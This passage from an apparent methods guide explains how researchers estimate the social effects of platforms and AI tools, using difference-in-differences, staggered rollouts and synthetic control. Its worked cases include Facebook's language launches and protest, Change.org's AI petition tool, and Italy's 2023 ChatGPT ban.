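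Even perfect data on internet use would not measure how much people use ranked feeds, which is what an evaluator of feed-ranking algorithms needs to know. The figures that Boxell and colleagues used count anyone who went online in the past three months, for any purpose, so someone who looked up a train time in 1999 counts as much as someone who scrolls through a ranked feed for three hours a day.

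The measure of online news is cruder. It comes from a single survey in 2020, and the economists assumed that the figure for 1995 was zero in every country. Each country's trend is therefore its 2020 level divided by 25. Reading a newspaper's website counts as getting news online, just as reading a post on Facebook does.

Studies of a single platform measure something closer to exposure. In *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries*, Falkenberg, Zollo and colleagues (2023) collected all 375 million public Twitter posts from one day in September 2022. They sorted politically engaged users in nine countries into two camps by which politicians they retweeted, and used software to score how toxic their posts were. In all nine, posts mentioning someone from the other camp were more toxic than posts mentioning someone from the same camp. The nine included Germany and Britain,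 where the economists' surveys had found that polarization fell.

A platform can have plenty of hostility even while the national average falls. This doesn't show that Twitter created the hostility, since people who already detested the other side may have taken their quarrels there. One day of data also cannot show a trend.

### How the economists' conclusion changed

Boxell and colleagues wrote in their January 2020 abstract that their findings were "less consistent" with explanations based on universal changes, such as the emergence of the internet and rising inequality, than with changes more distinctive to the United States. They kept this judgement in the version they released in June 2020.

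By August 2021 the abstract no longer made that claim. It gave the trends and added only that the economists relate them to trends in possible explanatory factors, as does the abstract that Boxell and colleagues published in 2024. They had also removed the formal model and its two predictions, and they now used the rank correlations instead of comparing average internet growth between countries where polarization rose and countries where it fell. In the published paper, they still list internet use among the factors without a positive association, but they also warn that firm conclusions are difficult with only twelve countries, especially because the trends in the explanatory factors are correlated with each other.

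The divergence survived these revisions, and the economists mainly changed what they were willing to infer from it. But some of the supporting numbers changed too. In January 2020 they argued that digital media could not account for rapid growth in polarization in the United States and Canada during the 1990s. In that version, Canada's slope before 2000 was +8.3 points a decade. In the 2021 revision, which added older Canadian surveys and fitted the two periods together, it was −0.1. Polarization in Canada may well have risen in the 1990s, but that increase no longer looks like part of a long rise that began before the internet.

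Public debate has largely relied on the early version. Soon after its release, the journalist Ezra Klein wrote, in a passage quoted by MacSurfer, that it lets us "reject" the theory that polarization is a by-product of internet use. Meta's *Europe Must Not Turn Against the Creative Use of Data* (2021) used the nine-country result to dispute that social media is the main cause of rising polarization. Raychoudhury made the same argument in 2022 and still described a study of nine countries, although she listed the August 2021 revision among her sources.

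According to Haidt, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the study to support a claim that social media use is correlated with lower polarization. The study's figure of −0.294 does not support that claim, because it is statistically insignificant and nearly disappears when the United States is excluded. The dispute has continued. A reviewer in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that Nick Clegg, Meta's former president of global affairs, had filled his book's defence of social media with the company's standard talking points.

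### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics about the internet's role have better evidence than the rank correlations. Before 2000, polarization in the United States was already rising by 2.8 points a decade. The three economists also found, in their Cato Institute brief *The Internet, Political Polarization, and the 2016 Election*, that over about 20 years their index of polarization grew twice as much among Americans aged 65 and over as among those under 40, although the older group used social media much less. A sceptic can add that elite polarization matches the differences between countries far better than internet use does, and that anyone who believes in a strong platform effect has to explain why polarization fell in Germany.

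The point about timing is the weakest of these. SNS's *Social Media and Political Polarization* (2020) counts the timing as circumstantial evidence in the other direction, because by some measures the American rise took off in the mid-1990s, just as the internet became a mass phenomenon. The comparison of age groups is harder for critics of the platforms to explain. Spillovers could account for it, for example if older people watch television programmes that social media has made angrier, but the spillovers would have to be large.

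The critics have a good reply on Germany, based on the factor the sceptics themselves favour. Experts judged that German parties moved closer together over the period, and the confidence interval for that trend excludes zero. If voters' hostility follows that of their parties, German polarization would have fallen without the internet, perhaps by more than it did. This is the kind of specific and plausible violation of the model that the economists had asked for in 2020. The German decline therefore neither proves nor rules out an effect of platforms there.

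### How large could a shared effect be?

The comparison rules out a uniform effect that outweighs national causes in every country, as long as we trust the German series. Let B be the number of points per decade that the system added in every country after 2000. If B had been larger than the size of the combined effect of national causes in each country, all twelve slopes would be positive. Germany's is negative, so national causes outweighed the system there.

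How far below that B must lie depends on how strong national causes can be, which the trends don't show. If national causes never move polarization by more than 6 points a decade in either direction, B must be at least 3.3 to fit the American rise of 9.3 and at most 3.6 to fit the German fall of 2.4. If they can move it by 10 points, B can be anything from −0.7 to 7.6. This wider range includes the zero effect that sceptics favour, but also an effect of 5 points a decade, which would be more than half of the American rise.

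An effect of 20 points would be much harder to defend, because national causes would have to lower polarization by more than 10 points a decade in all twelve countries at once.

These limits hold only if the effect is the same in every country. If it differs, the German slope places no limit on the American effect. B also includes every other change common to the twelve countries, so even the narrow range of 3.3 to 3.6 would not estimate the effect of the internet, let alone of feed-ranking algorithms.

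## Difference-in-differences when a system arrives country by country

The internet spread through the twelve rich countries at almost the same pace, so their trends could not be used to separate its effect from other changes they shared. Other systems spread less evenly. A company may launch in one country months before another because of translation, regulation or logistics. Until the second launch, the second country gives some idea of what would have happened in the first without the system. Difference-in-differences estimates the system's effect during this gap by subtracting the change in unexposed countries from the change in exposed ones.

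### Two countries and two dates

In the invented country, polarization rose from 30 to 40 points after a platform arrived. Suppose it rose from 25 to 32 over the same years in a neighbouring country without the platform.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the platform | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Country without it | 25 | 32 | +7 |
| Difference | 5 | 8 | +3 |

The neighbour's 7-point rise is an estimate of how much the first country would have risen anyway. The counterfactual is therefore 30 + 7 = 37, and the estimated treatment effect is 3 points.

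Comparing each country's change over time removes the neighbour's lower starting point, and subtracting one country's change from the other's removes the change common to both. This leaves the platform's effect, plus error and any difference between the two countries' changes in national causes. Researchers have to assume that this last difference is zero. This is the parallel trends assumption, that exposed and unexposed places would have changed equally without the system. If a bitter election added 3 points in the first country and the neighbour held no election, the table would look the same even though the platform's true effect was zero.

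The estimated effect also depends on whether change is measured in points or percentages. A rise from 25 to 32 is 28%. If both countries would have risen by the same percentage without the system, the counterfactual is 38.4 and the effect is 1.6 points. When countries start at different levels, their trends cannot be parallel in both points and percentages unless neither country changes.

The estimate can also be biased by spillover, which occurs if people in the neighbouring country hear and repeat what circulates on the platform. The platform has then caused part of their 7-point rise. If the spillover is 1 point, the true effect is 4 points, 1 more than the table shows.

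### The regression

With many countries and dates, researchers usually fit an equation with one constant for each country and one for each date:

Y(c,t) = L(c) + T(t) + b × E(c,t) + e(c,t)

Exposure, E, is 1 when country c has the system at time t and 0 otherwise, or it can be the share of people with access. The equation fits the four numbers above perfectly, with L at 30 and 25, T at 0 before and 7 after, and b = 3.

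Unlike the basic equation, this one has a single effect, b, for all countries and no term for national causes. Those causes are now part of the error, and any that coincide with launches are confounders that bias b.

### Checking the trends before arrival

Nobody can observe whether the countries would have moved in parallel after the system arrived, but researchers can check whether they did so before. An event-study plot shows the gap between exposed and unexposed countries in each period, minus the gap in the last period before arrival. The horizontal axis counts periods from arrival, so countries with different launch dates line up at zero. These are two invented cases:

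| Years since arrival | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap before arrival, in points | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Value on the plot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Widening gap before arrival, in points | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Value on the plot | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The gap ends at 3 points in both plots. In one, it was steady until the platform arrived and then began to widen, which looks like an effect. In the other, it was already widening by a point a year and continued at that rate.

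A flat line before arrival is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the system caused any later change. Surveys are noisy, so a test may have had little chance of detecting an earlier trend. A flat line also doesn't rule out a national cause that starts in the same year as the system.

The econometricians Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed replacing this pass-or-fail check with bounds. The researcher decides how far the trends might diverge after arrival for unrelated reasons, using the earlier divergence as a guide, and reports the range of effects that remains possible. Suppose the plotted values before arrival were 0.4, −0.1 and 0, so the largest change from one year to the next was 0.5 points. If unrelated causes could keep moving the gap by up to 0.5 points a year, they could account for up to 1.5 points by the third year of exposure, and an estimate of 3 would become a range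 from 1.5 to 4.5. If they could move it twice as fast, the range would run from 0 to 6. The conclusion that the effect is positive therefore holds unless unrelated causes moved the gap at least twice as fast as in the worst earlier year. Sampling error widens these ranges.

Another version suits a gap that was already drifting. It extends the drift in a straight line but lets its yearly pace change a little. In the widening case above, the drift of a point a year accounts for all 3 points. If that pace could change by up to 0.2 points each year, the effect in the third year of exposure would be between −1.2 and +1.2 points.

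### When early adopters serve as controls

A staggered rollout can produce a wrong answer even if trends are parallel. In another invented pair of countries, the only change is that a platform reaches A in year 2 and B in year 3. In each country, it raises polarization by 2 points in its first year and by a total of 6 points by its second.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0 | 2 | 6 |
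| Country B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every effect is positive, yet the ordinary regression gives b = 0, because b here is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, A rises by 2 points and B, still unexposed, does not change, which gives +2. Between years 2 and 3, B gets the platform and rises by 2 points. The regression uses A as the control for B in this period because A's exposure did not change. But A rises by 4 points as the platform's effect there grows, so this comparison gives 2 − 4 = −2. If A had reached 8 in year 3, b would have been −1, and the platform would have seemed to lower polarization even though it raised it everywhere.

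The error disappears if the full effect appears immediately and then stays constant. But platforms take time to gain users and habits take time to form, so evaluators should expect the effect to grow.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna avoid the problem by never using an exposed country as a control. Their method works in four steps:

1. Group the countries by the date, g, on which the system arrived.
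2. For each group and each later date t, take the change in the outcome since the last period before arrival.
3. Subtract the change over the same period in countries that still lack the system at date t.
4. Average the resulting effects with weights that the researcher chooses openly, for example by length of exposure.

In symbols, with u for the countries still unexposed at t:

effect(g,t) = [Y(g,t) − Y(g,g−1)] − [Y(u,t) − Y(u,g−1)]

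For country A in year 2, this gives (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2, which is correct. It gives no estimate for year 3, because it needs a country the system has not yet reached and none is left. If a country C had never received the platform and had stayed at 0, the method would correctly estimate year 3 effects of 6 in A and 2 in B.

### Facebook, one language at a time

Facebook opened to the world in English in September 2006 and added 62 language versions between 2007 and 2011. In *Facebook Causes Protests* (2020), Fergusson and Molina used this staggered rollout to study political protest. They found the launch dates of all 81 languages available by March 2016 and calculated, for 240 countries and territories, the monthly share of people whose first language Facebook offered. In Canada, the share was 59.6% when Facebook launched in English, 61.4% after the Spanish version and 83% after the French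 one.

The share measures access, so the economists also checked that it affected use. In one round of an African survey, people who spoke a language Facebook offered were 11 percentage points more likely to use Facebook or Twitter. Average use was 21%.

They counted protests with GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, for every month from 2000 to 2015. The outcome is the logarithm of one plus the number of protests, so a coefficient of 0.22 means roughly 22% more protests if the share of speakers goes from zero to everyone. The result depends on whether the regression lets each country have its own trend in protest:

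| Trend allowed for each country | Effect on protests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 | 0.108 |
| Straight line | 0.265 | 0.076 |
| Curve | 0.221 | 0.079 |

Fergusson and Molina prefer the lowest estimate. Few countries go from none of their people speaking a language Facebook supports to all of them, and a more typical increase of 34 percentage points implies about 7.5% more protests. They calculate that the world would have had close to 14% fewer protests over the whole period without Facebook.

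The estimate falls by more than a third when the model includes a separate trend for each country. Protest may already have been growing faster where Facebook arrived early, in which case the trends correct for that. Or the trends may absorb part of an effect that builds up slowly. The event study gives some support to the second explanation. Protests did not change noticeably before a new version arrived. The increase became significant a year after the arrival and levelled off at around 30% after two and a half years.

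A gradual increase like this also biases the ordinary regression. Fergusson and Molina use that regression, so countries whose languages came early serve as controls for countries whose languages came later. This pushed the estimate down in the invented example with countries A and B. It may well do the same here, although the direction of the bias is uncertain with 81 languages and partial exposure.

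### Removing every national shock

Elections, coups and recessions cause protests too, and a single set of date effects removes only what all countries share. The economists' answer was to compare regions within a country. They divided the world into 7,450 areas by language and gave every country its own constant for every month:

Y(r,c,t) = L(r) + T(c,t) + b × E(r,c,t) + e(r,c,t)

Here r is a region of country c. The term T(c,t) takes whatever value best fits that country in that month, so it absorbs anything that affects all the country's regions equally, including the national causes N(c,t) that made the long-run trends hard to interpret. The estimate then comes from comparisons within countries, such as between French-speaking and English-speaking parts of Canada before and after Facebook appeared in French. If a national election raises protest equally in both, T(c,t) absorbs the increase.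 Adding these terms gave an estimate of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.08, and raised Facebook's calculated contribution to protest over the period from 14% to 26%.

Country-by-month effects do not remove a shock that hits one language group, such as a dispute over schooling in French. They can also remove part of the effect an evaluator is looking for. If Facebook made national politicians angrier, and the politicians then stirred up protest across the whole country, the increase would be the same in every region and T(c,t) would absorb it. Protest that spreads from an exposed region to an unexposed one also shrinks the estimate.

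Economists who study mobile networks also compare regions within countries by when coverage reached them. Fergusson and Molina cite Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, who found that 3G networks, which brought fast internet to phones, reduced approval of governments in a sample of 116 countries. Manacorda and Tesei found that mobile phone coverage increased protest in Africa during economic hardship. These studies measure the combined effect of everything people do with a phone, whereas comparing language versions isolates the effect of one platform.

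### Did protest bring Facebook, or just make the news?

Facebook's users translated much of the site themselves, and the company launched each language version once they had translated enough of it. People in a country with unrest might therefore have translated faster to get a tool for organizing. To test this, Fergusson and Molina opened accounts in each language, listed the 100 most active translators, and worked out where about 95% of them lived. Countries where protest had grown in the year before a launch had neither more translators nor more translated phrases. The estimate also barely changed when Fergusson and Molina dropped the countries most likely to have influenced a launch. For example, Facebook may have added Portuguese with Brazil or Portugal in mind, but is unlikely to have done so because of events in Cape Verde.

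As a placebo test, they randomly reassigned the launch dates among languages many times. The actual estimate was far outside the range that the random dates produced. They also worried that the 2008 financial crisis, which coincided with many launches, might explain the effect, but the effect was larger in later years.

Reporting is a harder problem, because GDELT counts only protests that reached the news. If journalists began to find protests on Facebook, the count would rise even if the number of protests did not. When a version arrived, neither the number of outlets covering each protest nor the delay before the first report changed. A partly hand-checked database for Africa gave a similar estimate, 0.24 compared with 0.18 from GDELT, but its standard error of 0.14 makes it weak evidence.

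Survey answers are a better check because they don't depend on the press. Across three international surveys with about 700,000 respondents, people whose language Facebook offered were about 2.5 percentage points more likely to report protesting than people in the same country and year who spoke other languages. The average was 26%, but two of the surveys also counted people who said they might protest. In the European survey, which counted only actual protest in the previous year, the difference was 1.9 points and the average was 7%.

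### Where the effect was larger

The effect was largest in countries with a long record of protest. It was about 0.32 in a country one standard deviation above the average on that measure, compared with 0.18 in an average country. It was also larger where more people were online before Facebook arrived, where schooling was longer, and where oil and gas brought in more money.

Facebook increased protest most in very autocratic and very democratic countries, and less in those between. Fergusson and Molina suggest this is because democracies do little to obstruct protest, while people in autocracies have grievances strong enough to outweigh the risks. The effect was close to zero in the quarter of an election, probably because parties were mobilizing people anyway. It was larger when the economy was shrinking by more than 2% a year.

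These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, since oil producers differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. But they show how an evaluator with only a few countries could go wrong. For example, comparing two half-democratic countries in an election year might show no effect from a platform that had a substantial effect elsewhere.

The study is also limited as evidence on the harms of feed-ranking algorithms. Each new language version brought all of Facebook, including groups, events and messages, so the estimates do not isolate the effect of ranking posts. The increase in protest is not clearly a harm, either. Fergusson and Molina found no effect on coups, democracy or the quality of government, and a decrease in violent internal conflict.

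### A writing tool that reached Australia late

At least one generative AI tool has also arrived country by country. The petition website Change.org used an OpenAI model to build a tool that drafts a whole petition from a short description. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October 2023, eleven weeks before Australians. Two employees told the researchers that internal logistics caused the delay, so it was probably unrelated to Australian politics.

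Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Their main analysis covers English-language petitions from the four countries up to mid-December 2023. They calculated figures such as the median length for each country and week, then compared the changes across countries. They used Callaway and Sant'Anna's software, but the problem of early adopters does not arise because all three exposed countries got full access on the same date and Australia had none until after the period studied.

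| Outcome | Level before | Effect of access | 95% interval, errors grouped by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of words | 110 | +54 | 39 to 68 |
| Median reading level, in school grades | 8 | +1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −8.3 to +3.3 |
| Share with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | −11.6 to +1.0 |

Petitions also became more alike. The researchers represented each petition's meaning as a list of numbers and measured the similarity of every pair from the same country and week. Average similarity rose by 0.056 from a baseline of 0.240, or 23%. American spelling and vocabulary became more common in Canada, Britain and Australia once people there had the tool. For an evaluator concerned that AI makes political expression more uniform across countries, these are early signs of that harm.

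The extra polish did not bring more support. Student raters gave the later petitions higher marks for writing and persuasiveness, though this was a simple before-and-after comparison. The 10-signature threshold is low but has some practical meaning because Change.org notifies the named decision-maker at that point, according to *Change.org Impact, Victories, and Proof Points*, a company page from August 2026. Corpus and colleagues suggest that readers may distrust text that looks AI-written, that the drafts may lack local substance, or that people may do less to promote a petition they did not write. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

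### The test period and the other AI tools

For six months before the full launch, Change.org tested versions of the tool on some users in the three countries, but the researchers do not know which users or how many. Including these months in the "before" period would have put some AI-written petitions into the baseline and made the effect look smaller, and the "after" period would have mixed in many people without access if it had included them. The researchers therefore left out all 26 weeks and compared the 65 weeks up to early April 2023 with the 11 weeks from October.

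This is sensible, but it requires trends to stay parallel across a half-year gap. The remaining period also covers only October to December, when habits may differ between countries for reasons such as the Australian school year. As a placebo test, the researchers pretended the tool had arrived in October 2022 and found no significant effects, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely.

Australians could already ask ChatGPT to write a petition before the platform's own tool arrived. In the last full week before its arrival, the study's classifier labelled 27.7% of Australian petitions as AI-written, against 67.9% in the exposed countries. Some of the Australian figure is false positives, because the classifier had flagged 8.8% of petitions in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The rest comes from people using other AI tools. The study therefore measures the effect of a platform offering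 its own AI tool to people who can already use others, not the effect of having AI at all.

The 5.3-point fall is the estimated effect of having access to AI, which differs from the effect of using it. If access affects signatures only by making people use AI, the fall comes from the extra 40% or so of petitions that were AI-written, which implies a fall of about 13 points for each of those. This is only a rough guide because it relies on a single week's figures and an imperfect classifier, and assumes the 5.3-point estimate is correct.

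### What four countries can support

The analysis has 304 observations, one for each of four countries in each of 76 weeks. They are far from independent, because something that raises engagement with Australian petitions for a whole season affects every week of that season. Researchers allow for this by clustering standard errors, which treats observations within a group as related and only the groups as independent.

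Corpus and colleagues grouped the weeks by month in their main analysis, which gave 18 groups. This allows for a shock that hits all four countries in the same month, but not for one that lasts several months in one country. Grouping by country, which is how the company decided who got the tool, allows for lasting shocks but leaves only four groups. The p-value for the fall in petitions reaching 10 signatures is 0.001 with grouping by month and 0.074 with grouping by country.

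The researchers warn that four groups are too few for reliable standard errors and tend to make results look more significant than they are. For example, their standard error for reading level is 0.162 when grouped by month and 0.064 when grouped by country, although grouping by country should usually make it larger.

In a permutation test, only four countries could have been the one that got the tool late, so there are only four ways to assign the dates. Even if the actual assignment gave the most extreme result of the four, the p-value would be 0.25.

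The comparison also depends on a single control country, Australia, which held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, less than two weeks into the eleven-week period. If the campaign brought more signatures to Australian petitions, the other three countries would seem to have lost some by comparison. The fall appeared throughout the eleven weeks, so the referendum alone probably does not explain it. But Australia contributed only about 200 petitions a week, so the weekly share of its petitions that reached 10 signatures has a sampling error of around 3.5 percentage points.

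New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends did not match those of the exposed countries, so the researchers used them only in a synthetic control, a weighted average of the unexposed countries. This gave results in the same direction. But when the researchers adjusted for who was writing petitions, the estimates showed no clear fall or rise in support.

The change in the text is much better established than the fall in signatures. An increase of 54 words on a base of 110 is too large for ordinary national differences to explain easily, and it appeared separately in each of the first three countries, then in Australia when the tool arrived there. Before the tool, the word "implement" was in fewer than 1% of petition titles in every country. It jumped to between 4% and 5% in the first three countries in October, and in Australia around late December. National events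 could explain this only if they coincided with the tool's arrival both times. For signatures and comments, the safe conclusion is that any improvement was small, because the intervals include gains of at most 1 point in signatures and 3.3 in comments.

An eleven-week gap between countries was enough to detect a change in wording. Detecting a harm that builds up over years, as polarization may, would require a much longer gap, which Change.org no longer provides. By June 2026, its standard way to start a petition was AI-assisted, according to *How Change.org Works for Petition Starters and Campaigns* (2026).

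## Synthetic control and the case of a single country that bans a system

The Change.org estimates used Australia as the only comparison country, so anything else that happened there at the time could have affected them. When one country bans an AI system and dozens keep it, the evaluator instead has many possible comparisons and has to decide which best show what would have happened without the ban. A neighbouring country may be a poor match, and a plain average of all the others gives the least similar country as much weight as the most similar.

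Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller faced this problem when they studied California's 1988 tobacco control programme. Their solution, published in 2010, was to build a "synthetic California" from other American states, weighted so that together they resembled California before the programme. The method is called synthetic control.

For a ban, the counterfactual is the same country with the system still available. A ban that lowers polarization suggests that the system had been raising it. The ban's effect may differ in size from the system's original effect, because people may not return to their old attitudes when a system disappears.

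### Building the comparison country

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a donor pool, the countries where the event did not happen and that could plausibly resemble the treated country, which is the one where it did.
2. Give each donor a weight. No weight may be negative, and they must add up to 1. Choose the weights that make the donors' weighted average follow the treated country as closely as possible before the event.
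3. Keep the weights fixed and compare the treated country with the weighted average after the event. The gap is the estimated effect.

In symbols, with country 1 as the treated country and w(j) as the weight of donor j, the second step minimizes this sum over all the years t before the event:

Σ(t) [Y(1,t) − Σ(j) w(j) × Y(j,t)]²

Researchers often match on other characteristics as well, such as income.

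Suppose a country bans a platform at the start of year 5, while three donor countries keep it. The figures come from an invented index of polarization.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the ban | 38 | 41 | 40 | 48 | 47 |
| Donor P | 30 | 35 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Donor Q | 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| Donor R | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.6 × P + 0.4 × Q | 38 | 41 | 40 | 48 | 51 |

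Weights of 0.6 for P, 0.4 for Q and zero for R reproduce the first four years exactly. In year 5 the weighted average is 51 and the actual figure is 47, so the estimated effect of the ban is −4 points. Ordinary difference-in-differences, with all three donors weighted equally, would suggest that the ban raised polarization by 3.6 points, because polarization in year 5 was 5.25 points above its earlier average in the banning country and only about 1.7 points above it in the donors. The error comes from donor R, which was moving in the opposite direction all along.

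Because the weights cannot be negative, the comparison always lies within the range of real countries, but this leaves some countries without a match. For example, no weighted average of the other eleven countries that Boxell and colleagues studied could match the American rise in polarization.

If the weighted average misses the treated country by 5 points before the event, a 5-point gap afterwards is not evidence of an effect. A close match can also be luck, because with four surveys and 25 donors, some mixture will fit almost any history, including its sampling error. The match is convincing only when it holds over many observations, and most international surveys of polarization have too few. Evaluators can also test the match by backdating the event, for example by choosing the weights from years 1 to 3 only and checking that no gap opens in year 4.

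Donors must also be unaffected by the event and its side effects. Suppose Q's government copied the ban in year 5 and polarization there fell by the same 4 points, to 56. The weighted average would be 49.4, and the estimated effect would shrink from −4 to −2.4. Researchers call such a donor contaminated and usually drop it from the pool.

### Ranking the country among its donors

A standard error describes how much an estimate would vary between samples, but there is only one treated country and one ban, so researchers use placebo tests. They treat each donor country in turn as if it had introduced the ban, build a synthetic version of it from the remaining countries, and check how often the gap between the two is as large as in the country that did ban the system.

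Synthetic controls fit some countries better than others, so researchers divide each country's average squared gap after the event by its average squared gap before it. If the treated country's gap was typically 1 point before and 4 points after, its ratio is 16. A donor whose gap went from 3 points to 5 has a ratio of 25 ÷ 9, or about 2.8, even though its gap after the event is larger. The p-value is the share of countries, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated country's.

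With 19 donors there are 20 countries, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, however large the effect. With the three donors in the example, it cannot be lower than 0.25. Corpus and colleagues had the same problem because they had only three donors for the petition tool. Even with all twelve countries in the polarization study, the p-value could not be lower than 0.083.

Larger donor pools are easier to find when the units are not countries. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) estimated the effect of an American law on forum sections devoted to sexual deepfakes, using sections on other subjects as donors and ranking them by the same ratio. The rank can also be read literally as a probability only if every unit was equally likely to be the treated one. Governments do not ban platforms at random, and a country may ban one because something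 there is already changing.

### Synthetic difference-in-differences

If the banning country in the example had been 20 points more polarized in every year, it would have been above all three donors throughout, and no weighted average of them could have matched it. P and Q would still have predicted its movements perfectly. *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) combines synthetic control with difference in differences for cases like this.

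Their method chooses donor weights as before, but allows a constant gap between the treated country and the weighted average. It also adds a penalty for putting too much weight on a few donors. Then it weights the years, giving more importance to earlier years that resemble the period after the event. With v(t) for the weight of year t and "after" for the period following the event, the estimate is:

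effect = [Y(1,after) − Σ(t) v(t) × Y(1,t)] − Σ(j) w(j) × [Y(j,after) − Σ(t) v(t) × Y(j,t)]

Synthetic difference-in-differences becomes ordinary difference-in-differences when every donor and every earlier year has equal weight, and synthetic control when the year weights are all zero. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes the three methods this way and applies synthetic difference-in-differences to ChatGPT and coding activity.

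The original method needs the same units in every period, but most national surveys interview different people each time. Morin (2024), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences for Repeated Cross-Sectional Data*, averages the answers within each group and adds a third set of weights to account for differences in the number of respondents, which improved the estimates in simulations.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

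On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority moved to block ChatGPT. It argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, then restored access on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns.

Several economists treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes exposure in one place but not in others. They studied software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, because it timestamps every public action and records it in the same form in every country.

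Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. They looked at whether a user published a release, which is a packaged version of a program that others can download. On an average day, 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organization published one. On the first two business days of Italy's ban, that figure fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to Austria and France, or about 50%. It recovered over the next three business days.

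This result is fragile. The economists tested four outcomes in two groups of users, and only one of the eight estimates was significant. That estimate was about 2.4 standard errors from zero and would probably not remain significant after a correction for eight tests. They found no effect in a placebo test on activities where ChatGPT is no use, such as adding a member to a project. That makes a general disruption in Italy a less likely explanation, but the significant estimate could still be due to chance.

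The economists used a form of synthetic control for a different question, whether Italians got around the block, with other EU countries as donors. This version estimates the ups and downs the donors share and how strongly each country responds to them, then uses these estimates to predict Italy's path, instead of choosing weights directly. On 3 April, searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, were 52 points above the prediction on an index with a maximum of 100. Over the week, use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, was about 9% higher than predicted. The economists suggest that output fell because developers spent time finding a way back to ChatGPT. If so, the 50% drop reflects the effect of a sudden interruption more than the value of the tool.

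### Three answers from one ban

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the controls, and compared four working days before the ban with four during it. Overall output did not change significantly. Users with newer accounts were about 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day during the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Users with older accounts closed fewer reported problems, a more routine task, though this estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The main results no longer include a separate outcome for releases, the basis of the 50% figure.

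Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They collected data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks and matched Italians with similar users in the other two countries. During the ban, contributions in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the controls, and by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts. The abstract presents the 6.4% as the gain from access to ChatGPT, which assumes that gaining the tool raises contributions as much as losing it lowers them.

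| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 8,200 | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Control countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period compared | 2 days before, 2 during | 4 days before, 4 during | 8 weeks before, 4 during |
| Main outcome | Any release that day | Any output that day | Contributions per week |
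| Effect of the ban | −50%, only for users with an affiliation | No clear overall effect | −6.4% |
| Effect on newer users | No clear effect | +8% to +9% | −15.2% |

The different lengths of the study windows can explain at most part of the difference between the results. A few days can capture a rush to find alternatives or a productive period without distractions, whereas a month also captures slower work such as planning and testing. But Bonabi and colleagues also estimate a 7.9% fall in the ban's first week, which contains the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

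The studies also measure different outcomes. A programmer's drop from ten contributions a day to five counts as a large decline in one study and as no change in the other, though Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they use quantities. The studies define "newer" users differently as well. Kreitmeir and Raschky divided their sample roughly in half, at accounts created in 2017, while Bonabi and colleagues isolated the newest quarter. An effect concentrated among real beginners would be diluted in the larger group, but dilution alone would not turn a loss into a gain.

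The choice of controls also matters. Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped each control country in turn and got similar results. Bonabi and colleagues checked for earlier trends and found no significant difference in any single week, but their weekly estimates drift downward before the ban. Relative to the controls, Italian output was about 5% higher in the first four weeks of the study than in the four weeks just before the ban. If only those last four weeks are the baseline, the weekly figures average to a fall of roughly 4%. About a third of the 6.4% fall therefore depends on how an evaluator treats a decline that started before the ban.

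Some people evaded the ban and kept using the system, which probably weakens all the estimates. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs on their devices, so evasion may have been mostly for private use. The teams disagree on whether developers could switch to a rival. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's chatbot Claude and Google's chatbot Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give dates showing that neither had yet launched in the European Union. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found a smaller fall for projects in languages that Copilot supported (5.2%) than in others (8.5%). They concluded that few people had switched. Switching would produce a difference in this direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it happened.

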